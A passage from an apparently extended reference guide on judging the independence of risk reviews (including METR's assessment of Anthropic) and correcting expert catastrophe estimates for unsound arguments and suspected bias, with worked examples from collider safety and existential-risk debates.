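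Anthropic has since described better terms in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), which promises a METR team access similar to that of employees and states that evaluators should not own shares in the company. A Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), quotes the rules on publication. Anthropic cannot veto a review and may demand redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data and model architecture. METR may state publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. The November assessment came out three weeks after that announcement, yet its notice gives Anthropic the right to redact any non-public information. An assessor should therefore check the terms of the particular review, not the company's general policy.

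A second evaluator could help without exposing secrets. It would read the same redacted evidence, write down its own estimate before seeing METR's, and publish only that estimate and whether METR's conclusions followed from the evidence. Mowshowitz would go further and have Congress subpoena the full report. Until one of these happens, METR's evidence should count once, even when several sources draw on it, as Cotra's article and the AI Futures Project's revised dates both do.

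### Judging whether a review was independent

The three reviews could find different errors. Because WASH-1400 set out its reasoning at length, Lewis's group could see that the margins of error were too narrow, but it could not work out whether the central figure was too high or too low. The National Academies committee could question assumptions that one discipline had borrowed from another, but without calculations it could not measure their effect or catch a mistake in the code. METR could compare private figures with public statements, which requires someone inside the organisation.

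All three would have had trouble detecting an error that the reviewers shared with the people under review. For example, METR and Anthropic both measured progress by scores on well-specified tasks, and METR is uncertain how those scores relate to broader ability. If the scores overstate real progress, both sets of figures are too high.

Seven questions cover most of what an assessor needs to ask about a review.

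| Question | Lewis group, 1978 | National Academies, 2025 | METR, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who commissioned and paid for it? | The regulator that had published the study | Congress commissioned it, the nuclear weapons agency paid | Anthropic invited METR, donors paid |
| Who chose the reviewers? | The regulator, which included a critic | The National Academies | Anthropic chose METR |
| Did people from other disciplines take part? | Yes, physicists alongside reactor specialists | Yes, from many disciplines | Mostly specialists in testing AI |
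| What could they see? | The study and its supporting analysis, parts of which were hard to follow | Published research and classified models of emissions | Extensive internal data, though Anthropic could refuse requests |
| Did they recalculate anything? | They checked parts but did not redo the study | No | Yes, the growth in test scores, but they did not test the unreleased models |
| Can readers check the conclusions? | Largely | Only the unclassified part | Only in part, since most of the key evidence is redacted |
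| Can readers see disagreement and a reply? | The regulator responded formally | It is a consensus report that mostly avoids choosing between rival studies | METR disclosed that its team was not unanimous, and an Anthropic co-founder replied on social media |

Adding up the good answers would be a mistake because some questions matter more than others. For example, if the people under review can stop publication, the public may see only the favourable reviews, and good answers to the other six questions would not reveal this.

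## Correcting the estimate for errors and suspected bias

When someone finds a specific mistake, such as the bug in the AI 2027 code, the assessor can fix it and rerun the model. But the argument may also contain undiscovered mistakes, and the experts may lean in one direction by an unmeasured amount. Simple arithmetic can adjust the estimate for both, although its inputs are partly judgement.

### The chance that the argument is unsound

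Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a report can give the probability of a catastrophe only on the assumption that its own argument is sound. Let X mean that the catastrophe happens and A that the argument is sound. The catastrophe can happen with A true or with A false, but not both, so P(X) is the sum of the probabilities of those two cases. Each is the probability of the condition times the probability of X under that condition, which gives

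P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion. The argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and if it is flawed, the catastrophe has a one in a thousand chance of happening. Then

P(X) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 1.001 × 10⁻⁶

The corrected risk is just over one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure. Almost all of it comes from the second term, so making the original calculation more precise would barely change it. Even if the reported risk had been zero, the corrected risk would still be one in a million.

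P(X|not A) is the fallback risk, the probability someone would give if they discarded the argument. It is usually the hardest number to estimate. For Fouchier's laboratory, a reasonable choice is 0.01% per year, the bottom of Lipsitch and Inglesby's range. With that fallback, even a 1% chance that his argument is unsound would raise his estimate from once in 33 billion years to about once in a million years.

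### How often arguments fail

To estimate P(A), Ord and colleagues divide an argument into theory, model and calculation. The theory is the general background knowledge, the model applies it to the case, and the calculation works out the model's result. If T, M and C mean that each part is good enough for the purpose, and calculation errors are independent of the other two, then

P(A) = P(T) × P(M|T) × P(C)

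With probabilities of 99.9%, 99% and 99%, the whole argument has about a 2% chance of being flawed.

All three failures have happened before. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, but his theory was incomplete because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay produces heat. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the physics but left one reaction out of their model, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. In 1999 NASA lost a Mars probe because one piece of software produced data in imperial units and another required metric units.

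The evidence on how often such failures happen is indirect. Journals had retracted about 0.006% of the papers in a large biomedical database, but researchers used a statistical model to estimate that the rate would be 0.1% to 1% if every journal were scrutinized as closely as the leading ones. In hospitals, 1% to 2% of drug doses are wrong. Ord and colleagues assume that risk analysts are more careful, and suggest an error rate of about 0.1% per simple calculation. About 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* contained errors, mostly in rounding and copying.

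None of these rates measures P(not A) directly, because most rounding errors don't change the conclusion and many serious flaws never lead to a retraction. For the long models in nuclear winter research or AI forecasting, one in a thousand seems far too low, and a value nearer one in ten is easier to defend. Reviewers found serious problems in WASH-1400, Fouchier's calculation and the AI 2027 model, although these cases are well known partly because of those problems.

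### The collider safety reports

Ord and colleagues tested their method on particle colliders, which some critics feared could destroy the Earth by creating a black hole or an exotic form of matter. The usual reassurance is that cosmic rays have caused similar collisions throughout the universe for billions of years, and the Moon and stars have survived.

A 1999 analysis used a version of this argument for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York State and put the risk below two in a billion per year. The analysis had around 30 steps. If each had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the argument would have a 0.3% chance of being flawed, more than a million times the risk it reported.

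In 2005, when the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out an important flaw that experts had missed in the argument. The Earth's survival is weak evidence of safety, because nobody would be here to notice if the Earth had been destroyed. They corrected for this and lowered the upper limit on the risk to one in a trillion per year. A flawed argument can still have a true conclusion, which is a reason not to set the fallback risk too high. Ord and colleagues caution that the new limit also depends on assumptions that could be wrong, including a model of when planets formed.

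"Probing the Improbable" considers how reliable the safety argument for the Large Hadron Collider, near Geneva, would have to be. Destroying the Earth would have killed the 6.5 billion people then alive. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths, the chance that the argument is flawed, multiplied by the chance of disaster if it is, must be below 1,000 / 6.5 billion, or about 1.5 in 10 million. Even if the argument had only a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. The paper calls it overly bold to assume so low a value without a substantive argument, and concludes that the safety report should not be the final word. It stresses that these numbers are only illustrative.

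The conclusion depends almost entirely on the fallback risk. A physicist who discarded the safety report would still know that no well-tested theory predicts a dangerous black hole, which may justify a fallback risk far below 0.15%. But someone has to make that argument separately and let others check it. The collider's safe operation since 2009 provides almost no evidence about risks this small.

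Some physicists answered a concern that no critic had raised. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), one told the *New York Times* that there was a minuscule probability that the collider "might make dragons that might eat us up". He meant that quantum mechanics gives almost any event some tiny probability. Those probabilities exist even if the physics is correct, whereas the formula concerns the chance that the physics is wrong.

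A better objection is that the method could forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil is safe. Ord and colleagues reply that not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy the world, so the two risks cancel out. They also apply the method to their own paper. Even if there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and readers should accept reported figures as they stand, the reported risk of one in a billion becomes 0.9 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.1 × 10⁻⁶, or about one in ten million.

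### Which way the correction moves an estimate

The formula is a weighted average of the reported risk and the fallback risk, so it always moves the estimate towards the fallback. The table uses a fallback risk of 1%.

| Reported risk | 0.1% chance of a flaw | 10% chance | 30% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 0.001% | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 20% | 20% | 18.1% | 14.3% |
| 90% | 89.9% | 81.1% | 63.3% |

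The correction can raise a very low estimate by a factor of millions, but it lowers a high one only modestly. If the chance that the argument is flawed is f, the correction can lower the reported risk by a factor of at most 1/(1 − f), even if the risk is assumed to be zero when the argument is flawed. A critic who wants to cut an estimate from 20% to 2% on these grounds must therefore believe that the argument has at least a 90% chance of being flawed.

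A second argument can make the correction smaller. Suppose two arguments each put the risk at one in a billion and each have a one in a thousand chance of being flawed. If their flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. If the risk in that case is one in a thousand, the corrected total is about two in a billion, compared with about one in a million for a single argument. But if the second argument is flawed in 10% of the cases where the first is, perhaps because both rely on the same data, the total is about one in ten million. As with the effective number of experts, the gain depends on how much the arguments share.

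A 2008 analysis of black holes at the Large Hadron Collider had three layers of argument, each meant to apply if the one before it failed. It argued that any black holes would decay almost at once. If they did not, they would probably be unable to lose their electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have produced dangerous ones on Earth. If they were both stable and neutral, they would either grow too slowly to matter or have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. Ord and colleagues considered the combination much stronger than any single layer.

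### Correcting for a suspected lean

A lean, the shared bias b from the start of this reference, needs a different correction. The assessor converts the probability p into log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), subtracts the suspected lean, and converts the result back. Subtracting the lean directly from p could give a probability below zero, but converting back from log-odds always gives one between 0 and 1. For small probabilities, subtracting one unit of log-odds divides the probability by about 2.7. For a quantity that isn't a probability, such as a soot injection, the assessor subtracts the lean from the quantity's logarithm instead.

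Suppose an expert panel's median estimate is 20%, and the assessor suspects an upward bias of 1 ± 1 in log-odds, where the second number is a standard deviation. The log-odds of 20% are ln(0.25), or −1.39. Subtracting 1 gives −2.39, which is a probability of about 8%. The 95% range is −2.39 ± 1.96, or about 1% to 40%. This range includes only the uncertainty about the bias, so accounting for the experts' own errors would widen it.

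| Suspected upward lean | Centre | 95% range | Average probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 ± 1 | 20% | 3% to 64% | 24% |
| 1 ± 0.5 | 8% | 3% to 20% | 9% |
| 1 ± 1 | 8% | 1% to 40% | 12% |
| 1 ± 2 | 8% | 0.2% to 82% | 18% |

The wider range of 1% to 40% is more useful than the lower central estimate of 8%. The experts' 20% is still well inside that range, and a lean of 1 ± 1 leaves a 16% chance that they lean the other way. Someone who replaced 20% with 8% and planned only for that would be as overconfident as before.

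The last column gives the average probability, which is the figure to multiply by the harm when calculating expected harm. Uncertainty about the lean raises this average, because the probability can be much further above 8% than below it. With a lean of 1 ± 2, the average is 18%, close to the experts' figure. Critics therefore have little reason to reduce the expected harm if they are very unsure how biased the experts are.

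### Evidence for the size of the lean

The size of the bias has to be estimated from evidence, including the earlier checks. Weighting the answers in Müller and Bostrom's survey by the number of people invited lowers the mean from 18% to 12%, a shift of about half a unit of log-odds. For a survey with a 17% response rate and a mean of 10%, non-response can account for at most 1.9 units, because the mean of everyone invited would be 1.7% even if every non-respondent had answered 0%.

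AI experts and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament differed by 2.1 units (3% against 0.38%), but some or all of that gap may be the superforecasters' error. Both groups underestimated AI progress, and if that error carried over to their estimates of catastrophe, the correction would have to be upward.

When the evidence suggests that experts share an error but does not indicate its direction, the assessor should use a lean of zero with a wide margin, as in the first row of the table. This leaves the centre of the estimate unchanged.

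### The dispute over discounts

In *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)*, the philosopher Thorstad (2023) argues that leading estimates of existential risk are too high. One of his targets is *The Precipice*, a 2020 book by Toby Ord, the first author of *Probing the Improbable*. Ord put the risk of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics and 1 in 10,000 from natural ones. In the book's arguments, Thorstad finds mostly familiar facts about laboratory escapes, weapons programmes and cheaper biotechnology, and little that connects them to those numbers. For example, the book describes the size of the Soviet biological weapons programme but not how far it fell short of a useful weapon. Thorstad adds that a long US government report on making viruses more dangerous modelled at most 80 million deaths and never mentioned existential risk.

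Readers of the post made two good objections. First, Thorstad doubts that 10,000 repeats of COVID-19 would produce even one existential catastrophe, but he should consider 10,000 different natural pandemics, some of them far deadlier. Second, the lack of evidence that amateur biology is dangerous now is only weak evidence about how dangerous it will be in 2085.

Thorstad makes a strong case that the 1 in 30 estimate lacks support, but this doesn't show how far off it is. Without further evidence, it is better to widen the range around the estimate than to move it. A standard deviation of one in natural log-odds around 1 in 30 gives a 95% range of about 0.5% to 20%.

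The deeper disagreement is about the fallback risk. Thorstad notes that probabilities can be 10⁻²⁰ or smaller, so anyone who claims 1 in 10,000 needs a solid argument. Ord's formula suggests that no single human argument is reliable enough to support 10⁻²⁰. The two views are compatible for a pencil, because its fallback risk is also tiny. Nobody has shown what the fallback risk should be for engineered pandemics. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* raises a similar problem for AI. A forecaster who relies on past cases must first decide which ones are comparable, and in practice makes that choice by intuition.

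titotal (2026), in *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?*, proposes a much larger discount. When people rank many threats using very uncertain estimates, the threat at the top is likely to be there partly because they overestimated it. titotal simulated 100 threats with estimates that were typically wrong by a factor of 100 in either direction, and the top threat's risk came out more than 50,000 times too high in the median run.

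Readers replied that titotal's assumptions produced the result, and a short calculation supports them. The simulation draws the true risks from a power law that starts at one in ten million, and the chance of exceeding a given level of risk falls tenfold each time that level rises tenfold. The chance that any of the 100 threats has a true risk above 1% is therefore only about one in a thousand, so the model nearly rules out large risks before anyone estimates them. titotal answered with a run that had more varied threats and smaller errors, and the median overestimate was still above a factor of 100. It is plausible that risks are overestimated when they became prominent because someone ranked them highly, but the simulation can't measure the size of this bias, because the factor falls from 50,000 to the hundreds when the assumptions change.

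Beard, Rowe and Fox (2024, first published 2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, emphasise better methods more than discounts. They rated ten ways of estimating existential risk for rigour, treatment of uncertainty, ease of use and usefulness, and none did well on all four. Every source on AI in their review relied at least partly on subjective opinion. They found that researchers kept repeating poor estimates when better ones existed. One widely cited figure for supervolcanoes is higher than most others, and volcanologists often consider it pessimistic. Estimates can also err on the low side, as when one researcher estimating the risk of nuclear war openly chose evidence that would not make him look alarmist. A single discount for the whole field would therefore make some estimates worse. Beard and colleagues are also sceptical of researchers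 who adjust the output of an established model without the skill or resources to do it well.

Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute replied in *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe* that an existential catastrophe is an event above some threshold of severity, so estimating its probability requires studying how severe the event would be. He notes that most of the studies in the review did not estimate the probability of passing the review's own threshold, the collapse of civilisation. Before discounting one estimate because another is lower, an assessor should check that both refer to the same outcome, since an unbiased group asked about collapse will give a higher figure than an unbiased group asked about extinction.

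Baum also observed that the better methods are harder to use. In *Existential Risk Assessment* (2020), Beard, Rowe and Fox accepted this, but argued that the field could easily make its methods both better and easier to use.

The main objection to discounts is that the critic chooses their size, so the corrected figure may just be the critic's own opinion. To guard against this, the critic can apply the same reasoning to the other side. If a worried group's 20% deserves a one-unit downward correction because its members share training and friends, a sceptical group's 0.12% may deserve a one-unit upward correction for the same reason. That would raise it to 0.3%, with a range of 0.05% to 2.3% using the same margin. A critic who accepts only the first correction needs evidence that the worried group is more biased.

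Discounts can also count the same doubt twice. Suppose we subtract one unit of natural log-odds from Müller and Bostrom's reweighted 12% because worried people were more likely to answer. The estimate falls to about 5%. But if the reweighting already corrects for that selection effect, the unit should be subtracted from the unweighted estimate instead, which gives 7.5%. Experts may also have discounted their own figures. titotal mentions someone who privately thinks 20% but reports 5% out of modesty. It is best to ask the experts whether they have done this, and to list each reason for doubt next to the one correction it justifies.

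### Whether any correction changes the decision

A correction matters only if it could change what someone does. Suppose a disaster would cost $1 trillion and a safety measure would remove 1% of the risk. If the probability of the disaster is p, the measure saves p × $10 billion on average, so it pays for itself when p is above the measure's cost divided by $10 billion.

| Cost of the measure | Worthwhile above | With a range of 1% to 40% |
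|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 0.1% | Worthwhile throughout |
| $1 billion | 10% | Depends on the correction |
| $5 billion | 50% | Not worthwhile anywhere |

More work on the suspected bias could be worthwhile only for the $1 billion measure. The central estimate of 8% suggests rejecting it, but the average probability of almost 12% makes it worth about $1.15 billion, so a decision-maker who goes by expected value should accept it by a narrow margin.

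Many disputes about existential risk concern decisions of the other two kinds. Even the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration thought a 1% risk was already high, so a policy that makes sense at any risk above 1% does not depend on whether the true figure is 8% or 20%. Baum argues, in GCRI's summary of his reply, that an action with no downside is worth taking whatever the size of the risk. He adds that decision-makers often learn more from the analysis than from the final number.

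Even a very large discount may leave a choice between risks unchanged. One reader of titotal's article noted that in its basic model, the threat with the highest estimate is still the best one to work on, because shrinking every estimate preserves their order. If some estimates are much more uncertain than others, the uncertain ones shrink more, and the order can change.

A lower risk can even make prevention more valuable. Vanderbilt University's *Vanderbilt philosopher says optimism about existential risk is central to reducing it* (2023) describes Thorstad's argument that people who want to prioritise existential risk should stop insisting that it is high. In a simple model, surviving this century is worth five centuries on average, including this one, if the risk of extinction is 20% in every century, and fifty if it is 2%. Removing one percentage point of this century's risk is therefore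 worth ten times as much in the safer world. A measure that removes a fixed fraction of the risk is worth the same in both. If the risk is high now but will soon become very low, a higher estimate for this century does not weaken the case for prevention.

The value placed on the future needs the same scrutiny as the probability. *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad, 2023) argues that common calculations greatly overstate the benefit of reducing existential risk, partly because they ignore the risks that would remain. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2025) replies that the future could contain so many people, perhaps 10⁵², that even a hundredfold discount would not change the choice. This applies the test correctly if one accepts the population figure, but the decision then depends on a number with even less evidence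 behind it than the risk estimate.

The assessor should therefore work out which option is best at the lowest and highest plausible values of every disputed number, including the value of what is at stake. If the best option changes, the assessor should do further work on the number that changes it. If the best option is the same in every case, the assessor can stop correcting the estimate.
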